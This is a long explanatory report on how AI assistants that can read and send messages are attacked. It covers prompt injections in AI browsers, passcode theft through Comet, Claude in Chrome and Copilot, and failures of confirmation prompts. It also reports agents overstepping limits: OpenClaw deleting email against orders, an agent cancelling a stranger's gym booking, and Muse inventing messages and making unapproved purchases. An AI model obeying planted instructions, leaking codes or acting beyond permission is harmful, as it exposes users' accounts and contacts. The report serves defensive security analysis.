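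OpenAI and Zenity could both be right if OpenAI's update blocked this particular attack but left the underlying weakness in place. Zenity doesn't say when the attack last worked, so its account can't settle the matter. The two companies roughly agree about the underlying weakness. OpenAI had said in December 2025 that attacks of this kind might never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) had already warned, in the month Atlas came out, that a malicious website could trick the browser into messaging a user's contacts.

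OpenAI retired Atlas on 9 August 2026, four days after the Black Hat talk, but had announced the retirement in July. It moved the browsing features to the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension. The spokesperson said the new protections extend to the app's browser features. Zenity considered Atlas the best defended of the browser agents it tested, so unusual carelessness at OpenAI does not explain the attack.

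Zenity sells protection against such attacks, but academic researchers have reached a similar conclusion. A team at the University of Washington used one website to steal information from another in Atlas, and found the conditions for similar attacks in Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Chrome with Gemini. The browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

### What sending adds to reading

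If an assistant can send messages as well as read them, an attacker who controls it can message anyone the user knows and be trusted as the user would be.

Checking who sent a message, as phishing advice usually recommends, misleads the recipient when a friend's hijacked assistant sent it, because the message comes from the friend's real account and appears in the existing conversation under the right name and photo. Encryption confirms which account sent the message, but not whether a person meant to send it. An assistant that has read the earlier conversation could also mention things that only the friend should know.

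The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly described the same danger when he found OpenClaw installations whose control pages were open to the internet. According to Krebs on Security (2026), an intruder could impersonate the owner to their contacts, insert messages into ongoing conversations, and take out data in a way that looked like normal traffic. This intruder gets in through a badly configured control page rather than prompt injection, but can then do the same things and is just as hard for the owner to notice.

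An assistant's ability to send messages also allows an attack to spread. In Zenity's demonstration, the contacts received a message with instructions to sign up for the same newsletter, according to The Indian Express. A contact who used their own browser agent to sign up could become the next victim. Zenity showed the attack spreading from one account to its contacts but did not report a second hijacked agent.

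Whether such an attack grows or dies out depends on how many new assistants each hijacked assistant takes over. If it messages *n* contacts, a share *a* of them use an assistant that will read the message and can send others, and the planted text works with probability *p*, then the average number of new victims is

*n* × *a* × *p*.

The attack grows while each compromised assistant compromises more than one other on average. Suppose an assistant messages 200 contacts, 2% of them have a suitable assistant, and the text works a quarter of the time. The result is 200 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 1, so the attack barely sustains itself. These figures are only illustrative, and the formula ignores that friends share many contacts, which slows the spread. Still, the risk rises as more people adopt such assistants, even if the assistants become no more vulnerable. A simple cap would help, since letting the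 assistant message only ten people before asking the user again would lower the result to 0.05.

The attack doesn't need an assistant at every stage. A contact without one can still click the link because it seems to come from a friend. Conventional malware already spreads this way, by taking over people's WhatsApp Web sessions and sending an infected file to all their contacts.

### Mistakes that no attacker caused

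Assistants also send unwanted messages when there is no attacker, and the result can look just like an attack. In an attack, someone else's text causes the action, and the assistant would have behaved properly without that text. A filter for hostile text would not prevent the other unwanted messages because there would be nothing for it to remove.

The best-known case involves Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina who began using OpenClaw in late January 2026. At first it emailed him a daily news digest without trouble. After he gave it access to iMessage, he told Bloomberg, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. Some later accounts, including The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, report that all 500 went to random contacts, which makes the case sound worse than it did in the original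 report. Boyd called the software "dangerous" and changed its code to reduce the risk.

Bloomberg's report does not explain what went wrong, and nothing in it suggests that an attacker was involved. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said it was not finished and was meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks. He accepted that no setup was perfectly secure but blamed the main security breaches on users who had not read its guidelines, an explanation that does not address Boyd's contacts, who had no guidelines to read.

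Another OpenClaw user, who writes the blog Boxmining, has explained a smaller incident more fully. He had switched his agent from WhatsApp to Discord and thought he had disconnected the old account. Overnight, the agent tried to restore the WhatsApp connection. Each time his girlfriend wrote to him, it treated her as an unknown sender and replied with a pairing request, so she woke up to a series of strange automated messages. Pairing is the safeguard that keeps strangers from reaching the model. Here a configuration error caused it to send the unwanted messages, so better judgement by the model would not have prevented them.

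In a third case, the assistant lost an instruction its user was relying on. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, had OpenClaw sort through her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages quickly and ignored the orders to stop that she sent from her phone. She wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", in a post reproduced by Willison (2026).

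Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it had worked well. She suspects that the larger inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok on Her*. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the program replaces earlier parts with a summary, which may have left out her rule. Nobody appears to have confirmed this. If she is right, an instruction to ask first can fail just because the assistant has read too many messages. Atlas's instruction to ask before sending was also only text in a prompt, though defeating it took an attacker. A program that refuses to delete or send until the user presses a button avoids both problems, because the rule isn't in the prompt.

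Sometimes the assistant does pursue the user's goal, but harms someone else in the process. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged "openclaw"*, quotes an OpenClaw agent that was using an Australian gym's booking website for a user who was fourth on a waiting list. The agent found that the site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, then reported that the user had moved up to third. An agent with access to messages could do similar harm, for example by writing to someone in the user's name to get a result the user wants in a way the user would not approve of.

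Meta's Muse has made costlier mistakes. One employee said it booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to The Straits Times. Another said it mistakenly signed him up for premium dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026). Employees also received messages from Muse about childcare requests they had not made and orders they had not placed.

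A member of Meta's Superintelligence team offered an explanation for the stray messages in early November 2026. Muse's instructions pushed it to write to users between sessions, and when it had nothing to report, it seemed to make things up. What it made up tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. In this account, the instruction that caused the trouble came from Meta, so it was not prompt injection. Muse sent these messages to its own users, who could at least see that something was wrong. If it had sent them to the users' contacts, the recipients would have had good reason to think a friend had written them. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does.

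## How can one-time passcodes leak through an assistant?

A service that sends a one-time passcode accepts the right digits, entered in time, as proof that the person entering them controls the phone number or email address. It can't check this directly, so if an assistant reads the inbox and gives the digits to somebody else, that person can pass the check, and the service usually can't tell.

### The life of a code

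Someone enters a username or email address on a website and asks to sign in or reset a password. The service generates a random numeric code, stores it with that request, and sends it to the phone number or email address it has on file. If someone enters the code on the page where the request began before it expires, the service gives that browser access to the account and cancels the code.

The service sends the code to the account's owner but gives access to whoever requested it, who may be someone else. An attacker can often request a code from anywhere with just the victim's email address or username. The victim then receives a code they did not ask for, which the attacker needs to enter in their own browser to finish logging in.

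The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the sign-in rules for federal agencies, does not count typed codes as resistant to phishing. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* explains that typing in a code does not tie it to a particular sign-in session. A fake website can ask a visitor for a code and immediately enter it on the real site.

Before assistants could read messages, an attacker who wanted a one-time passcode had to fool the victim, infect or steal the phone, or persuade the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. NIST recommends that services look for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM or device, before they text a code. An attack through an assistant produces none of these signs, because the phone and SIM card stay with their owner and the assistant copies the code after it reaches the owner's inbox.

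NIST also requires the code to travel by a separate channel from the sign-in. Both channels may end on the same device, as long as the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. An assistant that can read messages and operate a browser can leak the code in this way.

NIST uses "one-time passcode" only for codes that a device or app generates by itself, and "out-of-band secret" for a code that a service sends. An assistant that only reads messages cannot find a code from an authenticator app, because that code never passes through an inbox, but an assistant that can see the screen might.

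### What a stolen code opens

How much an attacker gains depends on what the code is for. Some services email a sign-in code in place of a password, so anyone who can read the inbox can sign in. Other services require a password and use the code as a second check, so the attacker also needs the password, perhaps from an earlier data breach.

A reset code lets its holder choose a new password, which can also lock the owner out. Many services instead send a reset link with a long secret in the web address. The link works much like a code, because anyone who copies the secret can use it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) lets agencies use either form to recover an account. If the account normally requires two-factor sign-in, however, the owner must supply two recovery codes obtained by different methods, supply one code and pass another check, or prove their identity again. An attacker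 who could read only the victim's email would normally fail to take over such an account.

NIST forbids agencies to email sign-in codes, although they may email recovery codes and codes that confirm an address. Private companies don't have to follow these rules, and many send sign-in codes by email.

A payment code approves a single transaction, such as a purchase an attacker has started with a stolen card number. It does not give the attacker access to the account, but it may be enough to take the customer's money. A bank can include the amount and the payee in the message so that the customer can spot a fraudulent transaction. If an assistant passes on only the digits, nobody reads those details. None of the demonstrations described below involved a payment code.

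A person's inbox may contain a code for someone else's account. NIST allows services to send recovery codes to a trusted friend or relative the account owner has chosen, and to keep those codes valid for up to 24 hours longer than usual. The friend's or relative's assistant could leak a code that opens the owner's account.

### Ten minutes and a million combinations

NIST's rules require a sign-in code sent by a service to have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. Suppose an attacker requests one for a victim's account at 9:00.

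A six-digit passcode has 1,000,000 possible values, so three guesses have a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of succeeding. NIST requires the service to disable that sign-in method after at most 100 consecutive failures, and requesting a new code does not reset the count. Even an attacker who used all 100 guesses would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting into a particular person's account.

Now suppose the victim's assistant is under the attacker's control. The code arrives after five seconds. The assistant opens the inbox, reads the message and sends the digits out, which takes three steps of ten seconds each. The attacker needs another 15 seconds to type them in. The total is

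5 + (3 × 10) + 15 = 50 seconds,

so the attacker is in before 9:01, with more than nine minutes to spare. These times are assumptions, not measurements, but the whole process would have to be 12 times slower for the code to expire. Cutting the validity period to one minute would still not stop this attack. The limit on failed attempts doesn't help either, because the attacker enters the right code the first time.

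The attacker's harder problem is getting the assistant to read the inbox while the code is valid. Suppose the user asks for a summary once a day, at a time the attacker cannot predict. A code that lasts ten of the day's 1,440 minutes would have about a 0.7% chance of being valid at that moment. Recovery codes sent by text also expire after ten minutes, but NIST lets those sent by email last for 24 hours, so an emailed code would almost certainly still be valid when the user next asked for a summary.

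An attacker can avoid the wait by making the assistant start the sign-in or signal that it is ready. An agent that runs whenever a message arrives also makes the timing easy, if the attacker can get past any check on unknown senders.

### Comet: one click on a Reddit page

In *Agentic Browser Security*, published in August 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib of Brave got the assistant in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to request a one-time passcode as well as read it. Brave makes a competing browser.

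In one demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked a button in Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the page. One of the comments contained instructions hidden behind a Reddit spoiler tag, and Comet's assistant followed them. It copied the user's email address from their Perplexity account page, then used it to start a new login on a variant of Perplexity's web address where the user was not signed in. Perplexity emailed a one-time passcode, and the assistant read it in Gmail, where the user was already logged in. The assistant then posted the email address and passcode as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the Perplexity account.

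The attacker did not need to know who the victim was, because the assistant found the email address, requested the passcode, read it and sent it to the attacker. The user did nothing after clicking the summary button. The assistant did not need access to Gmail or the ability to post in order to summarise a Reddit page, but Comet gave it both because the user was logged in.

Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025. Perplexity had a first fix ready two days later, but Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. Another test on 13 August suggested that the problem was gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then added an update saying that, according to further testing, Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

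Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land. Two months after the August fix, Brave found that instructions could also reach the assistant through screenshots. Both companies may be right, since Perplexity was referring to one vulnerability and Brave to the kind of attack. Brave's broader finding matters more for a user worried about leaked codes.

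### Claude in Chrome: a script that watches the inbox

In Brave's demonstration, the model itself carried the passcode from one page to the next. Zenity Labs, the security company that made Atlas message a user's WhatsApp contacts, also targeted Anthropic's extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. Its *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack in which the model only has to start a program, which does the rest.

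The attacker sent the victim an email that looked like an invitation to coffee but contained hidden instructions. When the victim asked Claude to summarise recent emails, Claude followed the instructions and ran a script in the browser. Claude had refused to run code that looked suspicious, so the researchers disguised the script as a routine software component. Using the victim's Gmail login, the script read the inbox, watched for new mail and sent what it found to the attacker's server, while Claude gave the victim the summary.

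Zenity Labs used this access to take over accounts on three services. For Slack, the script sent the victim's email address to the attacker's server, which started a second copy of Claude in Chrome. That copy entered the address on Slack's sign-in page, and Slack emailed the victim a confirmation code. The script found the code in the victim's inbox and forwarded it to the attacker, who signed in. For the social network X, the attacker's software began a password reset and collected the code the same way.

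Claude.ai, Anthropic's website for using Claude, emails a sign-in link instead of a code. The script extracted the secret part of the link and used it to sign in as the victim. The attacker could then read old chats and uploaded files, and use services the victim had connected to Claude, such as Google Drive and Gmail. Access to connected services makes an assistant's account a valuable target in itself.

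All three takeovers worked without the victim's existing password, because control of the inbox was enough to sign in or reset the password. They do not show that the same attack would give access to an account that also requires something outside the inbox, such as a passkey.

Once the script was running, it could copy the passcode without Claude having to handle it, so training a model never to repeat passcodes would not stop this attack. Developers have to block the script when the model asks to run it, or limit what scripts can reach. The attack also worked in the extension's "ask before acting" mode, because Claude could run a script on a site the user had not approved.

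Zenity reported the weakness on 27 December 2025 and sent a second report, covering the account takeovers, on 12 January 2026. HackerOne, which handles such reports for Anthropic, closed the second as a duplicate the next day. On 27 January, Anthropic told Zenity that the second report was ineligible for its disclosure programme. The first report was marked "Informative" the same day. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the findings came out at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 as part of a set covering five AI browsers.

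Zenity Labs says the risks persist, but Anthropic has strengthened the extension since the original reports. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, describes software that scans incoming content for planted instructions and a separate check that compares each action with the user's request. Anthropic reports very low attack success rates with these safeguards, and a later section examines its figures. The announcement does not mention Zenity's attack, and Zenity does not say when it last tried the attack, so it is unclear whether the takeovers still work.

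### SearchLeak: an assistant that could only search

Comet could post on websites and Claude in Chrome could run scripts. Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search has a narrower purpose: finding things in an employee's mail, calendar and company files. Taler (2026), who works for the security company Varonis, showed in *SearchLeak* that it could still leak a security code.

The attacker sent the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft page. Part of the link normally holds search terms, but Copilot treated any text there as instructions. In the two browser attacks, the assistant read the planted text during a task, whereas here the text arrived as if the user had typed it. It told Copilot to find an email and put its title in the web address of an image. When the image appeared in Copilot's answer, the victim's browser tried to load it and sent the title out with the request. In Taler's example,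 the title contained a security code.

Microsoft had two safeguards against this, and both failed. One turned image code in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing, when the browser had already started to load the image. The other limited which websites the page could load images from. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the permitted list, and its image search would fetch a picture from any address in the request. The browser contacted Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen title in the address.

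Microsoft fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-42824 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft assigned the number on 4 June 2026 and rated the flaw critical, The Next Web reported. The numerical severity scores were lower, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026). WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) says nobody had publicly reported attackers using the flaw when Varonis disclosed it.

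Taler demonstrated that a code could leave the mailbox but did not describe using one to enter an account. Most codes in an inbox have expired, so an attacker would probably have to trigger a new one shortly before the victim clicked the link. An attacker already talking with the victim could choose when to send the link. If the account also required a password, the attacker would need that too.

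### How the code gets out

A six-digit code is short enough to fit in almost anything the assistant sends. The table lists five ways the code can leak and whether each requires the user to do anything.

| Route | How the code reaches the attacker | Does the user have to click or approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent message | The assistant texts or emails it | Depends on the assistant; OpenAI's Messages plugin asks by default |
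| Public post | The assistant posts it where the attacker can read it | Not in the Comet demonstration, after the click on "summarise" |
| Web address | The assistant, or a script it runs, contacts the attacker's server and includes the code | Often not; Claude in Chrome did not ask, even in its more cautious mode |
| Image | The assistant's answer contains an image with the code in its address, and the browser or app loads it | Not for the image; SearchLeak needed a click on a link to begin |
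| Link preview | A messaging app fetches the page behind a link that has the code in its address | Not once the app starts to build the preview |

An assistant can leak a passcode just by opening a web page. The browser requests the page by sending its address to the server, and the address can contain the code. The attacker's server records every requested address, so the attacker can find the code in its log even if the page is blank. An assistant's maker might reasonably require approval for sending messages and posting publicly but not for opening pages, because opening a page seems like only reading. That rule would not prevent this leak.

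Link previews are a particular problem for assistants in messaging apps. When a message contains a link, many apps fetch the page to show its title and a picture. The sender's phone, the recipient's phone or the app company's servers may fetch it, depending on the app. If planted text makes an assistant write a link to the attacker's server with a passcode in the address, fetching the preview can send the passcode to the attacker before anyone clicks.

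A link preview can leak a code even if the assistant may write only to its own user. In the earlier Telegram example, this limit would stop the agent from texting a code to a stranger, but the agent could still put a link containing the code in its reply to the user. The code would then leak when the app fetched the preview. Some apps build the preview while a message is still a draft, so the code could leak before the user could refuse to send it. None of the three demonstrations in this section used link previews, so these risks follow from how previews work rather than from a test.

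An attacker can also have the assistant show the user a link, but the user has to click it and may notice the strange address. Automatic routes avoid both problems. They are also hard to block with a list of approved websites, because the list has to exclude every site that will contact other addresses on request. Microsoft had overlooked that Bing would do this.

### From email to text messages

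All three demonstrations took codes or sign-in links from email. None tested SMS or iMessage, so they do not show how often an attack on text messages would work.

A one-time passcode sent by text works for anyone who enters it, just like one sent by email. An assistant with access to the Messages database can read the code. An assistant with notification access, like Muse in Reuters' tests, can also read it if the phone shows it in a notification.

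Brave's attack needed an assistant that could start a sign-in and read the resulting code. A user who installs OpenAI's Chrome extension and its Messages plugin gives ChatGPT both abilities, although OpenAI's safeguards might stop such an attack. An attacker who knows the victim's phone number could also start the sign-in from another device and text the victim the planted instruction at about the same time. If the victim asked the assistant to catch up on new messages, it would read the instruction and the code together.

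Other parts of the demonstrations would be harder to repeat. Zenity's script could watch Gmail because the victim's browser had access to it. A script on a web page normally can't open the Messages database on a Mac, so the assistant would have to read the passcode and include it in a tool call. The model could refuse to do this, or ordinary software could block the call. The attacker would also have less time if the service follows NIST's rules, under which a recovery code sent by text expires after ten minutes, compared with 24 hours for one sent by email.

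The accounts at risk may differ too. Zenity got into accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai through the inbox alone, but a bank that texts a code may also ask for a password, which would stop an attacker who can read only the texts. An assistant that reads both texts and email is more dangerous, because a service may send a reset link to one and a security code to the other. NIST asks for two recovery codes obtained by different methods so that one compromised channel is not enough, but one successful injection against such an assistant could expose both.

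NIST treats codes sent over the phone network as a restricted method, which agencies may use only if they also offer an alternative and tell people about the risks. It also recommends that a locked phone not display a code, although it may show that one has arrived. This protects the code from someone who picks up the locked phone, but not from an assistant that reads the stored message after the owner has unlocked the phone.

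### Instagram: a code sent to the attacker

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts using High Touch Support, Meta's AI support assistant, which was meant to help people locked out of their accounts. The attackers did not have access to anyone's inbox or assistant.

Krebs on Security (2026) described a video that appeared to show the method. The attacker used an internet connection that seemed to be near the target's home town, asked for a password reset, and then told the support assistant in a chat to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used it to reset the password. The code proved only that the attacker controlled the new address, which had no connection to the account's owner.

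In a letter to the Maine attorney general's office, Amber Hannah, an associate general counsel at Meta, wrote that the assistant had "functioned as intended", but that because of a bug in a separate part of the system, nothing properly checked whether the email address matched the one on the account (quoted in Devitt, 2026, *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*).

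Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta's design, which let a chatbot take someone through the entire recovery process. Meta's explanation doesn't really answer this criticism. If the assistant could trigger a reset for a stranger, account security depended entirely on a check elsewhere, and Meta should have made sure that check worked before connecting the assistant. Either way, the assistant was following instructions from the person it was talking to, so the attack didn't need hidden text.

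Meta put the number of affected accounts at up to 20,225. SecurityWeek reported that this figure covers accounts that had a password reset through the tool, did not use two-factor authentication and had probably been accessed by hackers. The real owners may have accessed some of these accounts, so the true number could be smaller. The Decoder instead described the figure as a minimum and reported that the attacks went on for nearly seven weeks. Meta's explanation of how it counted supports treating the figure as an upper estimate.

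Meta discovered the abuse on 31 May. It disabled the chatbot, cancelled the reset links and made the affected users choose new passwords. Two-factor authentication would probably have protected these accounts, because a password reset alone would not have let the attacker in. Neither the owners' choice of AI assistant nor the permissions they gave it made any difference.

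## Does the confirmation prompt show what the assistant will do?

A confirmation prompt is a dialog or spoken question that asks the user to approve an assistant's action before it happens. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends human approval as a defence against prompt injection, and Google has called it "a final safeguard", as Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* notes. (HITL stands for "human in the loop".) But even a careful user can judge only what the prompt displays.

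### What an approval has to guarantee

Designers of digital signatures faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. A digital signature is a number that a program computes from a file and the signer's secret key, and other people can use it to check that the signer approved that exact file. The program works on the file's bytes, but the signer decides by looking at a screen. If the file contains white text on a white background, or a field that changes with the date, the signature covers something the signer never saw. Designers therefore aim for "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the signature covers exactly what the display showed. For this reason, some banks give customers a small card reader with its own screen, which shows the payee and the amount and can't be altered by malicious software on the customer's computer.

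For an assistant that sends messages, the same standard has four parts:

- The prompt shows the exact recipient, including the number or address behind a name.
- It shows the full content, including links and attachments.
- It shows where the request came from, whether that was the user's own words or something the assistant read.
- The program sends exactly what the prompt showed, and only after the user approves.

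A program can do most of this without relying on the model. It stores the finished tool call, builds the prompt from the stored copy, and runs that copy unchanged once the user agrees. Showing the source of the request is harder because a tool call does not record which sentence of the model's input led to it. The program could still list what the model has read since the user's last request. If the user asked for a reply to their sister and the list includes a text from an unknown number, the user has a reason to check the draft closely, though the text doesn't prove an attack.

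Users sometimes want the assistant to act on other people's requests. OpenAI suggests having Codex find tasks in a message thread, such as booking a dinner or submitting a receipt, and complete them. The user has then agreed in advance, but only in general terms, to let other people's messages determine what the assistant does. OpenAI advises users to specify the thread or sender, the action to take, and whether the assistant should pause before completing anything. A good confirmation prompt for this kind of task would quote the message that led to the action. A receipt request from a colleague can produce the same tool call as one from a stranger in the same group chat, so the user could not tell from the call alone who made the request.

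### Text outside the visible area

In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp test, Cursor asked for approval before sending the message that contained the stolen data. The dialog showed the real tool call, so a user who examined all of it could have caught the attack. But it identified the recipient only by phone number, and people who pick contacts by name would have trouble recognising a wrong one. The message also appeared to say only "Hi", because a wide gap after that word pushed the stolen data past the right edge of the box, and Cursor's design hid the scroll bar that would have shown there was more to read.

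Developers could fix both weaknesses with ordinary code. The dialog could wrap long lines and mark long stretches of blank space. It could also look up the number and warn the user if it isn't in their contacts. The lookup would have to use names the user has saved, since a stranger can choose any account name. Imperva's contact card hid its instruction beyond the visible part of a name, exploiting the same kind of shortened display.

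Telling users to scroll would not be enough. Checkmarx, which sells software-security tools, studied coding assistants, which ask users to approve commands instead of messages. In a terminal, a very long command can push its harmful part off the top of the screen. An attacker can also put harmless-looking text before that part, so a user who scrolls to the beginning sees nothing wrong. Checkmarx suggests limiting the length of prompts, though it doesn't consider this a substantial defence on its own. A limit would rarely affect a messaging assistant because most text messages are short, and the assistant could refuse to send anything too long to display in full.

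### A description that an attacker can change

Many confirmation prompts show both the action and a short explanation of it. Claude Code, for example, shows a one-line summary. Checkmarx found that planted text could change this summary, so an attacker could write both the command and the description the user relies on. Checkmarx calls this technique "Lies-in-the-Loop". It says it doesn't know how Claude Code produces the summary, but recommends that programs derive such descriptions from the finished action. A messaging assistant could do this with a fixed template that shows the recipient's number, whether it belongs to a saved contact, and how many characters and links the message contains. Planted text could not reword this description because no model would write it.

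Planted text might also forge part of the dialog itself. Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for the VS Code editor, uses Markdown, a set of simple codes for formatting text. Checkmarx researchers typed Markdown into the assistant themselves, rather than planting it in something the assistant read. The formatting took effect in an approval dialog, but only after the user had answered, and they accept that this created no additional risk. If an assistant applied the formatting before the user answered, an attacker could hide the real command and display a harmless one in a convincing box. Checkmarx suspects that some assistant already applies formatting this early or will in the future, but it did not demonstrate one.

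Neither vendor treated the reports as vulnerabilities. Checkmarx sent Anthropic two reports in late August 2025, and Anthropic classified both as "Informative", outside its threat model. Microsoft received its report on 15 October 2025 and closed it on 4 November without a fix. It replied that the behaviour required several non-default actions by the user, did not reproduce reliably in different environments, and came with warnings. It also said its engineers would look at making the behaviour clearer to users. Microsoft's decision is easy to defend for formatting that appeared too late to mislead anyone, but Anthropic's is harder to defend because the altered summary appeared before the user decided. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* points out that coding assistants often depend heavily on confirmation dialogs and lack other defences that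 OWASP recommends.

### The wrong target

A prompt can also name something other than what the action will affect. In July 2026, *GhostApproval*, by the cloud security company Wiz, described this problem in six coding assistants. The attack uses symbolic links, which are files that point to another file. If a program writes to a link without checking where it leads, the change goes to the other file. An attacker can publish a software project containing a link that looks like a settings file but points to the file that controls who may log in to the developer's computer. When the developer asks the assistant to set up the project, the assistant follows the project's instructions and asks to edit the settings file. If the developer approves, the edit changes the login file and the attacker can log in.

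In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning text identified the file the link pointed to, but the approval prompt showed only the link's harmless name. Claude Code could have found the target without the model, since operating systems provide a standard way to look up where a link leads.

Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the problem as a flaw and fixed it between May and June 2026. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had announced no fix by the time Wiz published its findings. Anthropic rejected the report. It argued that users must confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code will work in it, and that the user in this case had then approved the edit. Wiz presents this as a coherent position but replies that "informed consent requires accurate information". Wiz has the stronger argument about the prompt. Trusting a folder might reasonably cover changes inside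 it, but the edit changed a file outside the folder, and the prompt did not mention that file.

Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. This conflicts with Wiz's table of affected products, which lists version 2.1.42, a version that should already have had the warning. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards warn users before writing to sensitive files through a link.

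Another flaw in Windsurf and Amazon's assistant was that they changed the file before the buttons appeared, so the user could only undo the change. An undo button may be acceptable for a document draft, but it is little use for a text message, which the recipient could read within seconds.

None of these tests involved messaging, but a name in a messaging app works much like a symbolic link. "Mum" stands for a number, and a group's name stands for a list of members that can change. A prompt that shows only the name is accurate as long as the app sends the message where the user expects. If planted text has led an assistant to save a new number under an old contact's name, the prompt would still show "Mum". Showing the number helps only users who remember it, so the prompt should also show whether the number changed recently.

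### One "yes" to two questions

A spoken confirmation can fail in a way that a button does not. In *Gemini's Secret Affair* (SafeBreach, 2026), Or Yair used the ability of Google's Gemini voice assistant to read Android notifications aloud. The planted text could arrive through any app that lets a stranger trigger a notification, including SMS, WhatsApp and Signal.

Google had already blocked an older version of the attack, in which planted text told Gemini to take an action the next time the user said something like "yes" or "thanks". When Yair tried this, Gemini refused every time. However, Gemini did take the action if it had just asked the user about it and the user had agreed. He concluded that Google's software probably compared the user's answer with Gemini's last output and allowed the action if the answer made sense as a reply. He worked this out by trial and error, so Google may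 have designed the check differently.

To satisfy the check, Yair's planted text made Gemini ask two questions at once. One asked for permission to take the attacker's action, but in a way the user would not understand or notice, such as in a foreign language or in on-screen text that Gemini did not read aloud. The other was harmless and in English, such as whether the user was still there. When the user answered "yes" to the harmless question, Gemini treated the answer as permission for the attacker's action.

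Yair used this method to open a victim's smart windows and to save a false name in Gemini's long-term memory. He also got Gemini to schedule a task that would read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm, so a single misunderstood "yes" could authorise an action that repeated indefinitely. SafeBreach says Gemini's memory is tied to the user's Google account, so poisoning it through a phone could affect what the assistant does on a tablet or smart speaker.

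Voice makes this attack easier. When Gemini asks a question, it turns on the microphone and waits for a reply, which encourages the user to answer. People also tend to have notifications read aloud when they can't hold the phone, for example while driving. These users hear only part of Gemini's output, but the check apparently used all of it.

The same research showed that a user can't rely on the assistant to identify who made a request. Planted text made Gemini announce a message that the named person had never sent. The attacker didn't need to know whom the victim trusted, because Gemini could take a real sender's name from the other waiting notifications. If an assistant reads out a fake request attributed to the user's manager and then offers to carry it out, the user may understand the action and still approve it, wrongly believing that the manager asked for it.

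SafeBreach reported the findings to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, software that looks for hostile text, had stopped the attacks. Google made the fix on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. SafeBreach published the findings on 3 June 2026. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* says the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the method in real attacks. According to The Hacker News (2026), users can control only whether Gemini can read notifications. They can disconnect Gemini's Utilities app or turn off the Google app's notification permission.

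According to SafeBreach, the fix detects the planted text. It is unclear whether Google also changed how Gemini matches a "yes" to an action. If it did not, an attacker whose text gets past the classifier might still be able to exploit an ambiguous "yes". In a more reliable design, ordinary software, rather than the model, would issue the confirmation prompt. It would name one action in the user's language, both aloud and on the screen, and accept the next answer for that action only.

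### Actions that never reach the prompt

Even a well-designed confirmation prompt doesn't help if the harmful action doesn't trigger it. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* reported this problem in an OpenAI extension that had more than 185,000 downloads within a month of its release. The extension adds a ChatGPT sidebar to Google Sheets. Users who turn off its "Apply edits automatically" setting would expect to approve changes before ChatGPT makes them.

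PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security risks, tested the extension with automatic edits turned off. A user working on a financial model imported an outside spreadsheet that contained hidden instructions, then asked ChatGPT to help combine the data. ChatGPT followed the instructions and ran the attacker's script, which used the permissions the user had given the extension. The script copied the financial model to the attacker's server, then followed links from one workbook to the next until it had copied 12. ChatGPT never asked for approval. Pressing the stop button in the sidebar did not end a script already running.

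The approval setting apparently covered edits ChatGPT made itself but not what a script could do after ChatGPT started it. Claude in Chrome's "ask before acting" mode had a similar gap in the passcode attack described earlier.

PromptArmor told OpenAI about the problem on 8 May and received an automated reply. It followed up on 12 and 18 May, heard nothing more, and published its findings on 27 May. The blog post *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Found Exfiltrating Workbooks via Single Prompt Injection* (harumarx, 2026) reports that OpenAI then responded with a statement dated 31 May and a fix.

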